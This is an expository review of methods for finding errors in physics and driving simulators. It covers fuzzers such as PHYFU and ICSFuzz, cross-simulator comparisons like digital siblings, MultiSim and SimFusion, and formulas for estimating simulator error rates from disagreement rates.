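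With real friction, two pucks that start at different places with different speeds can slide to a stop on the same spot, and the final state doesn't show how either one began. Xiao and colleagues therefore excluded friction, and argue that many simulations leave it out anyway because engines handle it poorly. That is a large omission for robotics, since robots need friction to grip a cup or walk across a floor. The relation also misses any error that still leads different starts to different final states, so both oracles would pass an engine that doubled the strength of gravity in every run.

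After each test, PHYFU reorders the waiting seeds by their distance from the nearest seed that caused no error. It runs the most distant first because it assumes that seeds close to one that caused no error probably won't cause one either. This scheduling increased the number of errors found in each of the eight set-ups, typically by 30 to 40 per cent and in one case by 195 per cent.

The eight set-ups covered four engines: Brax, Nimble, Taichi and NVIDIA's Warp. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one other scene, such as a robot arm or a chain of rods. PHYFU ran 10,000 inputs in each set-up and flagged 5,932 of the 80,000. The bouncing balls produced 1,183 flags in Brax, 1,128 in Taichi, 709 in Nimble and 427 in Warp. These counts can't be used to rank the engines, because Xiao and colleagues chose the tolerances by hand, using their knowledge of each engine and scene.

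Many of the flags concern gradients rather than motion. Of the 1,183 flags in Brax's ball scene, at most 284 involved a wrong position or velocity, while 669 involved a gradient that pointed in the wrong direction. Someone who only scores plans with an engine would never notice a wrong gradient, but someone who trains a policy with it might.

Some flags are probably false. Xiao and colleagues found no clear fault in 341 of them, about 6 per cent, and treat these as possible false alarms. Some of the gradient errors may also be false alarms. The method assumes that the motion is not chaotic, but half the set-ups consist of balls that bounce off walls and each other, and such collisions quickly amplify small differences. In a long enough run, even correct gradients could fail to bring the final states together.

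The strongest evidence that PHYFU finds real faults is that people traced some of its flags to bugs in the code. By publication, Xiao and colleagues had identified seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Besides Nimble's doubled impulses and Brax's missed collisions, the paper describes a fault in Taichi's compiler, which translated the code for motion correctly but mistranslated one instruction in the code for gradients. To save time, Warp stored small programs on the graphics processor and replayed them, which sometimes broke the gradient calculation and gave some parameters a gradient of zero. A programmer who reviewed only the equations of motion would have missed both the Taichi and Warp faults.

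These results all describe versions from 2023 or earlier, such as Brax 0.1.0 and Warp 0.7.2, so they are evidence about how physics engines fail, but not about how often current versions fail.

### Collisions that CARLA does not report

A simulator can compute a crash correctly and still fail to report it. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched for such cases in CARLA 0.9.13. In one, the corner of a car hit the back wheel of a bicycle and knocked it over, but the collision detector reported nothing, so a search for dangerous scenes would discard this one as safe.

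The oracle compares two parts of the same simulator, CARLA's collision detector and its bounding boxes. An object's bounding box is the smallest box that contains it. If the boxes of the car and another object overlap by more than a set amount and the detector reports no collision, the fuzzer records a missed collision.

The fuzzer ICSFuzz starts from crashes that CARLA detects. Fu and colleagues reasoned that missed collisions should closely resemble detected ones, so a search that starts from safe driving wastes most of its time. They used 58 papers and two official sources of accident reports to choose common types of crash, then built six basic scenes, including a car running into the vehicle ahead and a pedestrian crossing the road. In one, the test car drives at 20 metres per second behind a car doing 10. The fuzzer then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps, and moves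 on once it has produced too many scenes without a collision.

Fu and colleagues compared ICSFuzz with DriveFuzz, an existing fuzzer for driving software, after giving DriveFuzz the same oracle. They also tested two altered versions of ICSFuzz. Each fuzzer ran for 36 hours.

| Fuzzer | Missed collisions found | Types found | Share of scenes with a missed collision, crossing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
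| DriveFuzz | 12 | 3 | 3.1% |
| ICSFuzz with random changes | 65 | 9 | 9.5% |
| ICSFuzz starting from safe scenes | 148 | 10 | 13.9% |
| ICSFuzz | 473 | 10 | 36.1% |

ICSFuzz found about 39 times as many missed collisions as DriveFuzz. The paper's headline figure of 10 to 20 times compares the shares of scenes with missed collisions. DriveFuzz was at a disadvantage because it is designed to find mistakes in driving software, so it also varies the weather and lighting. The two altered versions of ICSFuzz are a fairer comparison. Replacing the small steps with random changes worsened ICSFuzz's results more than starting from safe scenes did, which suggests that the steps mattered more than the starting point.

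The oracle relies on bounding boxes, which can overlap even when the objects inside them don't touch. The box around a bicycle, for example, is mostly empty space. This error is most likely at corners and in light contacts, and in six of the ten types the car only grazed the other object, so the boxes alone would be weak evidence. But CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases and fixed some of them, and one received an entry in CVE, the public register of security flaws.

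Fu and colleagues do not trace the cause in the code, so the 473 scenes could come from one bug or several. They suggest that the detector may have too little time to react to fast collisions, since missed collisions were somewhat more common at medium and high speeds.

### Judging physics from video

PHYFU and ICSFuzz both read exact positions from the simulator. Testers who have only a video need a person or a trained model to recognise impossible motion. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,000 clips collected from computer games, half of which showed a physics failure such as a car hovering above a street. The best detector, which prompted Google's Gemini model to rate how natural the motion looked, classified 69.2 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

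This detector caught 62 per cent of the failures and flagged about 24 per cent of the normal clips. If one run in a hundred contained a failure, fewer than 3 per cent of the runs it flagged would contain one. Newer models may well do better, since several of the detectors relied on models from 2024. But the clips were probably easier than the cases a robotics engineer would face, because most came from players who had noticed something odd and posted it online.

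### Comparing versions of one simulator

Comparing two versions of one program avoids most disputes about modelling. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google run two versions of a program on the same input to find bugs that conventional test cases miss.

Differential testing can also compare two modes of one program. *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues, 2018) tested Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a machine and its controller as connected blocks and then simulate them. Simulink can simulate a diagram directly or translate it into faster code first, and the results should match. The team's fuzzer, SLforge, generated random diagrams that resembled 391 public ones and ran each in several modes. It also altered diagrams in ways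 that should not affect the output and checked that it stayed the same. In about five months, the team reported 12 bugs. Simulink's maker confirmed 10 of them, including 8 that were new. An earlier fuzzer had found no new bugs, perhaps because its diagrams were too small and simple.

When two modes simulate the same diagram, a difference between their results is hard to attribute to a modelling choice. But a block with the wrong formula could give the same wrong answer in both modes, and comparing them would then miss the error.

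The largest comparison of releases here is much more recent. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, examined the small simulated tasks that researchers use to test learning algorithms. Their method relies on equations that every correct state or run must satisfy. Reacher, for example, is a flat arm with two links, 10 and 11 centimetres long. If θ₁ and θ₂ are its joint angles, the horizontal position of its fingertip must be

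x = 0.10 cos θ₁ + 0.11 cos(θ₁ + θ₂).

For each such equation, written as p(x) = 0 where x now stands for the whole state, they compute how badly a simulator violates it:

r = RMS(p(x)) / RMS(‖x‖ᵈ)

RMS is the root mean square, a kind of average size, and d is the degree of the polynomial p. Dividing by the size of the state makes different equations easier to compare. For a quantity that should stay constant during a run, such as energy, the numerator is its spread over the run. The equation that fails shows where to look for the error, and a further step works out which physical constant would explain it. When the second link was 13 centimetres long instead of 11, the method returned a length ratio of 1.3 between the links, where the correct ratio is 1.1.

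Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in their own copies of two tasks, including wrong masses, a missing term in the equations of motion and swapped outputs. With exact data, the method's equations detected all 15 and identified the broken rule each time. In all seven cases where a single constant was wrong, the method also identified which one. But plain differential testing, which started both simulators from the same states and compared their outputs number by number, detected all 15 faults both with exact data and with added measurement noise. With noise, the equations detected only 12. The equations are therefore useful mainly for finding the cause of a difference, and they don't yet cover walking robots with many contacts.

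The same paper compares 350 pairs of published releases across 11 versions of standard tasks, giving both releases in each pair the same starting states and actions. In the 275 pairs that did not use MuJoCo, every number matched exactly. In the other 75, the results either matched or differed on the first step by no more than rounding would explain. The comparison could detect real changes, since raising one mass by 30 per cent in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, made the results differ widely.

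In one task, a simulated double pendulum balanced on a cart, a tester could easily have reported a change that never happened. The outputs of 13 pairs of releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first step, but eventually by as much as the output allowed. The gap grew about tenfold every 32 steps, which is how chaotic motion amplifies a rounding difference.

The number 350 makes the audit sound broader than it is. The 275 exact matches come from comparing every pair of 11 releases on five simple tasks. Two releases that exactly match a third also match each other, so comparing each release with the oldest would have established the same thing in 50 comparisons. Well-maintained projects also try to keep these tasks unchanged so that researchers can compare new results with old ones.

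### Why unchanged releases can still be wrong

Comparing releases cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found such a mistake in Reacher, present in every MuJoCo configuration they installed, by checking the fingertip position against its equation, which requires only one release. After each step, the task's code read the new joint angles but a fingertip position left over from an earlier stage of the calculation. The two disagreed by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is far too small to affect anyone's results. Adding one instruction to refresh the position removed the disagreement.

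Acrobot has a larger error of the same kind. Its default time step of 0.2 seconds is so long that the pendulum's energy, which should stay constant, drifts by about 0.36 per cent. The drift is identical in every release. It also hides other faults. At this step length, the energy check missed even a 30 per cent error in the length of a link, whereas with a step of 0.05 seconds it flagged an error of 0.1 per cent.

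McKeeman pointed out in 1998 that checking whether a result has changed is useless unless somebody knows that the old result was correct. Comparing releases works best just after a developer fixes a bug, as when PhysX 5.4.0 changed the threshold behind the false contacts in version 5.3.1. Even then, the comparison shows only that the versions differ, and someone still has to work out which is right.

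### Why a hit rate is not an error rate

PHYFU flagged 7.4 per cent of its inputs. Even if every flag were correct, this would not be the engines' error rate, because the fuzzer searched for inputs that were likely to fail. In one set-up, its scheduling nearly tripled the number of errors found without any change to the engine. The results of ICSFuzz and DriveFuzz differed even more. In scenes with a crossing pedestrian, the share of missed collisions ranged from 3.1 to 36.1 per cent depending on the fuzzer, although the simulator (CARLA) and the oracle were the same. These figures measure how good each fuzzer is at finding one kind of error, not CARLA's error rate.

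Repeated bugs distort the count further. McKeeman observed that random testing keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. A single repair might therefore remove hundreds of PHYFU's 5,932 flags. The number of flags per bug depends on how often the fuzzer creates the conditions that trigger it. For example, collisions between several balls at once might be common in a fuzzer's scenes but almost unknown in a warehouse. Conversely, PHYFU left out friction, so its hit rate counts friction errors as zero, however often a robot that grips things would encounter them.

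McKeeman proposed counting failed tests per million as a measure of quality, treating the answer given by the majority of compilers as correct. This is reasonable for comparing several compilers on the same random tests, or for checking whether one compiler improves over time. However, it measures failures on generated programs rather than on the programs people write. To learn how often a simulator is wrong in use, an engineer has to sample cases as the real search or deployment will, or know how strongly the fuzzer favoured each kind of case and correct for it.

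## Where driving simulators disagree about the same test

Simulators written by separate teams should share fewer mistakes than two releases of one simulator, which can share a mistake for years. Since 2020, several research groups have run the same driving tests in two or three separately written simulators. They mostly wanted to test driving software, and they reasoned that a failure that recurs in a second simulator is less likely to be caused by a fault in the first. Their results also show how often simulators disagree and why a single agreement rate summarizes this poorly.

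### Reproducing one test in several simulators

Running the same test in two simulators requires a description of the test that doesn't depend on either one. A lane-keeping system only has to steer along its lane, so a short list of points marking the road's path is enough. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) gave the same points to each simulator, which drew a smooth curve through them and built a two-lane road along it.

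The CommonRoad format describes a traffic scene by its road network, fixed and moving obstacles, vehicle models, goals and constraints. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) uses the format to pass scenes between a simulator and planning software. *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that runs the same scenario in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional simulator.

Such a description fixes the layout but not the rest of the test. Biagiola and colleagues also matched:

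- the look of the scene (asphalt, white edge lines, a yellow centre line and green ground), because the driving software steered from camera images
- the frame rate, at 20 images per second
- the car's top speed, at 30 kilometres per hour
- the driving software, which they trained on equal numbers of images from each simulator
- the rule for failure, which was that the car left its lane.

The physics of the two simulators was deliberately left different, because the second simulator would have added little if the physics had matched too. BeamNG models a car as points joined by springs, so the body can bend, while Udacity treats the car as rigid.

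How close the match must be depends on what the engineer is testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that participating engineers judged a simulator adequate or inadequate for a particular purpose, not in general. A simulator good enough for testing a car's route planning may be useless for testing how well the car recognises a pedestrian in shadow.

### Equal failure rates, different failures

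*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The study tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In every test, a car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position to find safety violations, in which PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

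Moving even this simple test from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took a two-month research visit. The team removed buildings and shadows, matched the sky and lighting, and wrote code to convert coordinates, angles and units. Some differences remained, such as the pedestrian, who was a man swinging his arms in PreScan and a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi also missed about a fifth of the messages Pro-SiVIC sent it, so the team ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most common result.

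The searches produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 57.3 per cent of PreScan's scenarios and 59.0 per cent of Pro-SiVIC's, so the choice of simulator made little difference to the total. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Result | 400 scenarios found in PreScan | 400 scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in both simulators | 78 | 212 |
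| Violation only in the simulator that the search used | 151 | 24 |
| Violation only in the other simulator | 38 | 0 |
| Violation in neither | 133 | 164 |
| Same verdict | 52.8% | 94.0% |

Only 34.1 per cent of the violations found with PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 89.8 per cent of those found with Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Running the same software, the two simulators agreed on 94 per cent of the scenarios chosen by the Pro-SiVIC search but only 53 per cent of those chosen by the PreScan search. The lower figure is little more than chance, since unrelated results would have matched in about 47 per cent of cases, given the number of violations in each simulator.

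Of the 151 scenarios that were violations only in PreScan, 106 were not violations in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian moved differently and no longer came close to each other. PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes, so it can't have caused the difference. In the other 45, the car and the pedestrian still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

How much the simulators disagreed also depended on what was measured. When Pro-SiVIC's 400 scenarios ran in PreScan, the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area changed by a metre or less in 348 of them, but the time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195. The time to collision comes from the simulated sensor, and PeVi records it as 4 seconds whenever the sensor misses the pedestrian, so a small change in the sensor's output can cause a large jump. Borg and colleagues recommend test goals that depend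 as little as possible on such components.

The only conclusion about PeVi that both simulators support is that it fails when the car is fast. Every scenario at 72 kilometres per hour or more was a violation. Results from Pro-SiVIC alone would have suggested that the pedestrian's direction and speed caused the failures. Since nobody drove a real car through these scenarios, the study can't show which simulator was closer to the truth.

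### Digital siblings

Borg and colleagues advised engineers to rely mainly on results that hold in several simulators. Biagiola and colleagues turned this advice into a procedure, which they call digital siblings. They searched for difficult roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They grouped the roads by the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend, and multiplied the two failure rates for each group:

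p = p₁ × p₂

The product p is high only if both simulators report many failures. For example, on roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25, one driving network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so p was zero.

The team checked these predictions by running the roads in a third simulator, a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car. A digital twin is a simulator that copies one particular machine. The network passed all the example's three-turn roads in the twin, so Udacity's failures on those roads were false alarms when judged against the twin.

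The full results were less clear. The team tested two versions of each of three driving networks, six cases in all. In four cases, p correlated better with the twin's failure rates than either simulator did alone, but its correlation coefficient was at most 0.066 higher than the better simulator's. In another, p did worse than both simulators, with a correlation of 0.450 against 0.469 and 0.521. The method seems most useful as protection against picking the worse simulator, since a team without a twin cannot know which one that is.

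Multiplying the rates also discards information about whether the same roads fail in both simulators. If half the roads in a group fail in each simulator, p is 25 per cent whether the same half fails in both or the two halves don't overlap. The method gives a low score to any real failure that only one simulator reproduces, which is a serious drawback if missed failures are the main worry.

The twin is itself a simulator. An earlier study found that driving networks steered much the same way in the twin as in the small physical car. That supports using the twin in place of a toy-sized car on a test track, but it is weak evidence about a full-sized car on a public road.

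### Searching in two simulators at once

The siblings method runs a complete search in each simulator before comparing them, so it can spend hours refining failures that the other simulator will reject. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead ran every candidate road in both simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, gives each road four scores:

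- how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the first simulator
- how far it strayed in the second
- the difference between these two distances
- how much the road differs from roads already tried.

The search varies the angle and length of each road's five segments. It favours roads that are unlike earlier ones and on which the car strays far, and by similar amounts, in both simulators. One road ranks above another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

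Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, ViT and TCP, using each pair of simulators from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Donkey was the digital twin in the siblings study but has no special status here. On average, 70 per cent of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. The paper's abstract reports a 66 per cent improvement over one simulator, but going from 47 to 70 is an improvement of only about 49 per cent.

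"Valid" here means only that a failure recurred in every simulator tried, which is why Sorokin and colleagues also call these failures simulator-agnostic. They took up to three failing roads from each group of similar roads and ran each one five times in any simulator that the search had not used. To guard against flakiness, they counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. None of these tests used a physical car. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 papers, that research on MultiSim and digital siblings has not established that agreement between simulators implies agreement with a physical test.

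The comparison with single-simulator search is also uneven, because a failure found by MultiSim had to recur in one new simulator, while a failure found by single-simulator search had to recur in two. If each new simulator confirmed a random 70 per cent of failures, MultiSim would score 70 per cent and single-simulator search 49 per cent, a gap close to the reported one. Real confirmations are not independent, so this calculation does not show that MultiSim's search added nothing. But the fairer comparison is with digital siblings, whose failures were checked in the same way as MultiSim's and which came within five percentage points of MultiSim.

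Searches in one simulator generally found more failures in total than searches in a pair, so a higher share of valid failures does not necessarily mean a higher number of them. For DAVE-2, the search in Udacity alone produced the most valid failures of any method, though the best pair produced roughly as many.

### How the pair and the driving system change the result

The confirmation rate averaged 70 per cent but varied widely, and the best pair of simulators to search in for one driving system was the worst for another. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed 98.5 per cent of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98.1 per cent for ViT, but only 25.9 per cent for TCP. When it searched in BeamNG and Udacity, Donkey confirmed 55 per cent for DAVE-2 and 80 per cent for TCP.

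Changing the pair also changes the simulator that does the checking, so these figures mix two effects. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steered less well in Udacity than in the other two. A simulator in which cars leave the road easily will confirm most failures found in another simulator, whatever their cause, and this may explain some of the 98 per cent figures. All three networks completed 16 easier roads in every simulator, so they did not always fail in Udacity. A better test would be to measure how often the networks fail in Udacity on difficult roads that they complete in BeamNG and Donkey.

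Udacity's weak steering can't explain the low figure for TCP, which was also checked with Udacity. But that figure is uncertain, because each run produced only about four valid failures on average and the rate varied widely between the six runs. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey together are better at exposing faults in control, because their cars move differently, while BeamNG and Udacity expose faults in perception, because their images differ. This guess fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

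Some of the disagreements involved lane changes. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on segments shorter than 15 metres that led into a left turn, while in Donkey it kept to its lane. Cars in BeamNG also tended to change lanes after a sharp bend near the end of the road, perhaps because of how the simulator draws the road's end. Nobody traced these differences to the code, so they could come from bugs, modelling choices or how each network reacts to unfamiliar images.

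The team also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would disagree, and used it to discard roads where disagreement was likely without running them. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the share of valid failures for TCP from 25.9 to 44.3 per cent, but lowered it for DAVE-2 from 98.5 to 92.9 per cent. The roads predicted to cause disagreement lay mostly between the groups that fail and those that pass, as expected, because a slight difference in steering near the 2.2-metre limit can change the result.

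Someone looking for errors in the simulators would want the opposite search, one that favours roads on which the two simulators differ most. Sorokin and colleagues ran such a version of MultiSim, in effect a fuzzer for discrepancies, to collect training data for the classifier.

### Choosing between a cheap and a detailed simulator

Predicting when simulators will agree can also save computing time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) pair a detailed simulator with a simpler, faster one and run a scenario in the simpler one only if the two are likely to give the same verdict. They tested two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, which simulates laser sensors. The simpler one gave the software exact obstacle positions and moved the car with a simple formula. For FrenetiX, which plans a car's path, the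 detailed simulator was BeamNG and the simpler one was CommonRoad's two-dimensional simulator. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to 4 times faster.

SimFusion works in four steps:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts agree.
2. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
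3. During the search, it runs a scenario in the cheap simulator if this probability exceeds 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one.
4. It reruns the failures from the cheap simulator in the detailed one and keeps those that recur.

The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. All four methods had the same amount of time for each scenario. The surrogate method replaces some runs with a model's predictions of the detailed simulator's scores.

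| Method | Crossing pedestrian | Car cutting in | Motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |

The first two scenarios tested Autoware Mini and the third tested FrenetiX. SimFusion found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer runs of that simulator. Sorokin and colleagues also compared SimFusion with choosing the simulator at random. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX, so the classifier's predictions helped.

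These results depend on treating the detailed simulator, CARLA, as the truth, which overstates its accuracy. CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 36 kilometres per hour covers 1.5 metres, but the verdict in the pedestrian scenario depended on whether a moving car came within one metre. Some disagreements may also be noise, since other researchers have found CARLA's verdicts flaky, although Sorokin and colleagues saw little sign of this in preliminary tests.

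### Agreement on the easy cases

To train the classifier, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The simulators' verdicts agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these agreements were passes. Only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, or about 10 of the 592, resulted in a failure in both simulators.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the two simulators disagree. The main text says the simpler simulator misses failures much more often than it raises false alarms. But a footnote gives figures for precision (the share of the simpler simulator's failures that the detailed one confirmed) and recall (the share of the detailed simulator's failures that the simpler one caught) which imply that false alarms were more common than misses. These figures also fit the agreement rates only if one swaps the labels of the two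 driving systems. It is therefore safest to quote them as ranges, 6.5 to 9.3 per cent for precision and 11.3 to 25.4 per cent for recall.

Both simulators reported a failure in only about 4 to 7 per cent of the scenarios in which at least one did. This figure is the same whichever kind of disagreement was more common.

A program that returned "pass" for every scenario would never find a failure, yet it would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the simpler simulators did. By the footnote's figures, it would have agreed on 85 to 93 per cent of scenarios. If false alarms and misses are swapped in the footnote, it would have agreed on 74 to 82 per cent, which is still more than the simpler simulator managed for either driving system.

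The same problem affects the classifier's accuracy. Its best F₁ score on the pedestrian scenario was 0.87, where F₁ combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. A rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 at Autoware Mini's overall agreement rate. The comparison with random choice is much better evidence that the classifier learned something.

Confident predictions that the simulators would agree were often wrong. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that SimFusion had never run in the detailed simulator because they had passed in the simpler one, and reran them in the detailed one. There, 20 per cent of the sample failed for the crossing pedestrian and 16 per cent for FrenetiX. SimFusion finds more failures than the other methods, but an engineer should not assume that the scenarios it passes are safe, even in its detailed simulator.

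Any test set with many easy scenarios can inflate agreement in this way. Suppose two simulators agree on only half of 100 borderline scenarios but on all of 900 easy ones. They agree on 95 per cent overall, and adding more easy scenarios would raise that figure without improving either simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for comparisons between simulated and physical tests to report all four combinations of pass and fail, and to separate routine scenarios from those near the limit. This separation would also help in comparing two simulators. Disagreement is unsurprising near the limit, so a disagreement about a routine scenario is stronger evidence that one of the simulators has an error.

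## Estimating an error rate from disagreements

Two simulators can agree on a case because both are right or because both make the same mistake, so their agreement rate doesn't determine how often either is wrong. To estimate an error rate from disagreements, an engineer has to either assume something about the shared mistakes or measure them.

### Defining the contamination rate

A simulator's contamination rate is the share of candidates whose simulated score is wrong by more than a stated tolerance:

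c = P(|s(x) − r(x)| > τ)

Here x is a candidate drawn at random by a stated procedure, s(x) is its simulated score, r(x) is its true score, and τ is the tolerance. For a pass-or-fail requirement, c is the share of candidates that get the wrong verdict.

The error rate means little until the engineer has chosen the requirement, the tolerance and how to draw candidates. Suppose a simulated car passes 0.9 metres from a pedestrian, but a real car would pass at 0.6 metres. The simulator's verdict is right if the requirement is to avoid a collision, but wrong if the requirement is to stay at least 0.75 metres away. If the engineer scores the distance itself, the 0.3-metre difference counts as an error at a tolerance of 0.1 metres but not at 0.5.

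How candidates are sampled can matter even more. Zhou and colleagues found false contacts in PhysX that mainly affected tasks with thin-walled containers, so a contamination rate for "robot tasks" would depend heavily on the share of tasks that involved containers.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as the true score. The contamination rate covers only bugs and numerical errors if the standard is an exact solution of the equations the program is meant to solve, but it also includes errors from modelling assumptions if the standard is a physical measurement.

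The contamination rate also differs from the number of bugs. A single badly chosen threshold caused the false contacts in PhysX, while a simulator with fifty bugs could have a very low contamination rate if they all appeared only in very unusual scenes. Disagreements between verdicts provide evidence about the contamination rate. Estimating the number of bugs requires other methods, which begin by tracing each discrepancy to its cause.

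### Two simulators give a floor but no ceiling

Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of candidates on which each simulator gives the wrong verdict, and let j be the share on which both do. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the simulators disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The first is wrong alone on a share e₁ − j of the candidates, and the second on e₂ − j, so the disagreement rate is

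d = e₁ + e₂ − 2j,

which rearranges to

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 = d/2 + j.

The mean error rate of the two simulators is therefore half their disagreement rate plus their joint error rate. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same identity for binary classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

The mean error rate is at least d/2, because j can't be negative. The two simulators that Borg and colleagues compared disagreed on 47.2 per cent of the scenarios from one search and 6 per cent of those from the other. Their mean error rate was therefore at least 23.6 per cent on the first set and 3 per cent on the second.

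The identity gives no useful upper limit on the mean error rate, because j could be as large as 1 − d. If two simulators disagree on 10 per cent of cases, their mean error rate could be anything from 5 to 95 per cent. The upper end is implausible, but 15 per cent is quite possible, since it requires only that both simulators fail together on a tenth of the cases. The identity also does not show how the errors are divided between the simulators. With 10 per cent disagreement, one simulator could be perfect and the other wrong on a tenth of the cases.

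The identity assumes that each candidate has one right verdict. This may be false near the limit of a requirement, because a real car might clear an obstacle on one attempt and clip it on the next. The identity also needs a small change for scores, because two simulators can both be wrong and still differ. If two scores differ by more than 2τ, at least one of them must be wrong by more than τ. The mean contamination rate is therefore at least half the share of such cases.

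### Three simulators with independent errors

Independence supplies the missing number. If the simulators' errors are independent, and their error rates are p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the cases. Substituting this for j gives

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂),

where d₁₂ is the disagreement rate between simulators 1 and 2. This is still one equation with two unknowns, but a third simulator adds two more equations and only one more unknown. Multiplying the equations for the pairs that include simulator 1 and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair gives

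(1 − 2p₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives an equivalent formula for estimating the error rates of online workers whose answers nobody has checked. The formula requires every error rate to be below one half. Without this requirement it would have a second solution, because three simulators that are each wrong 95 per cent of the time disagree exactly as often as three that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time.

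Suppose the disagreement rates are d₁₂ = 0.10, d₁₃ = 0.12 and d₂₃ = 0.14.

| Simulator | (1 − 2p)² | Error rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 × 0.76 / 0.72 = 0.844 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 0.80 × 0.72 / 0.76 = 0.758 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.76 × 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.684 | 8.6% |

Simulator 1 gets the lowest rate because it disagrees least with the other two. If these figures came from 1,000 random cases, the 95 per cent margin on its rate would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 100 cases it would be about 4.6 points, more than the estimate itself.

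The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose each of three simulators is wrong on a random 5 per cent of cases, but simulators 1 and 2 also share a fault that makes both of them wrong on another 5 per cent. The formula then gets the ranking backwards:

| Simulator | True error rate | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The shared fault makes simulators 1 and 2 agree more often, and the formula counts this agreement as accuracy. Simulator 3 is right in the cases where the other two share a mistake, but disagreeing with them raises its estimated error rate. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives the general result that a positive correlation between two sources' errors inflates the estimated accuracy of both and lowers that of the third. The engineer could not detect this from the data, because three equations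 with three unknowns leave no extra equation to check the estimates against.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes a partial check that uses a fourth simulator. Each simulator then belongs to three of the four possible trios, so the engineer gets three estimates of its error rate. In the paper's experiments, the estimates matched when the errors were nearly uncorrelated and conflicted when the correlations were large. Adding an independent fourth simulator to the example above would give estimates of 4.7, 4.7 and 9.8 per cent for simulator 1, and this mismatch would clearly signal a problem. But if all four simulators shared the fault, every trio would give 4.7 per cent for every simulator, so the estimates would match even though they were about half the true rate.

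Joglekar and colleagues also tested their formula on real people, including students who graded coursework and workers who compared photographs. The formula's premises were false in all their data, since people made more mistakes on hard tasks and the two kinds of mistake were not equally common. The confidence intervals still contained the measured error rates about as often as they should have, or more often. This is mildly encouraging, but it may not carry over to simulators. The photograph test had only 48 tasks, which makes the intervals wide, and a wide interval can contain the true rate even when the estimate is biased. With 10,000 simulated cases, the interval would be narrow, and the same bias could easily put the true rate outside it. In one of the three data sets, the "correct" answer was the majority's answer, so a mistake shared by most of the workers would have counted as correct.

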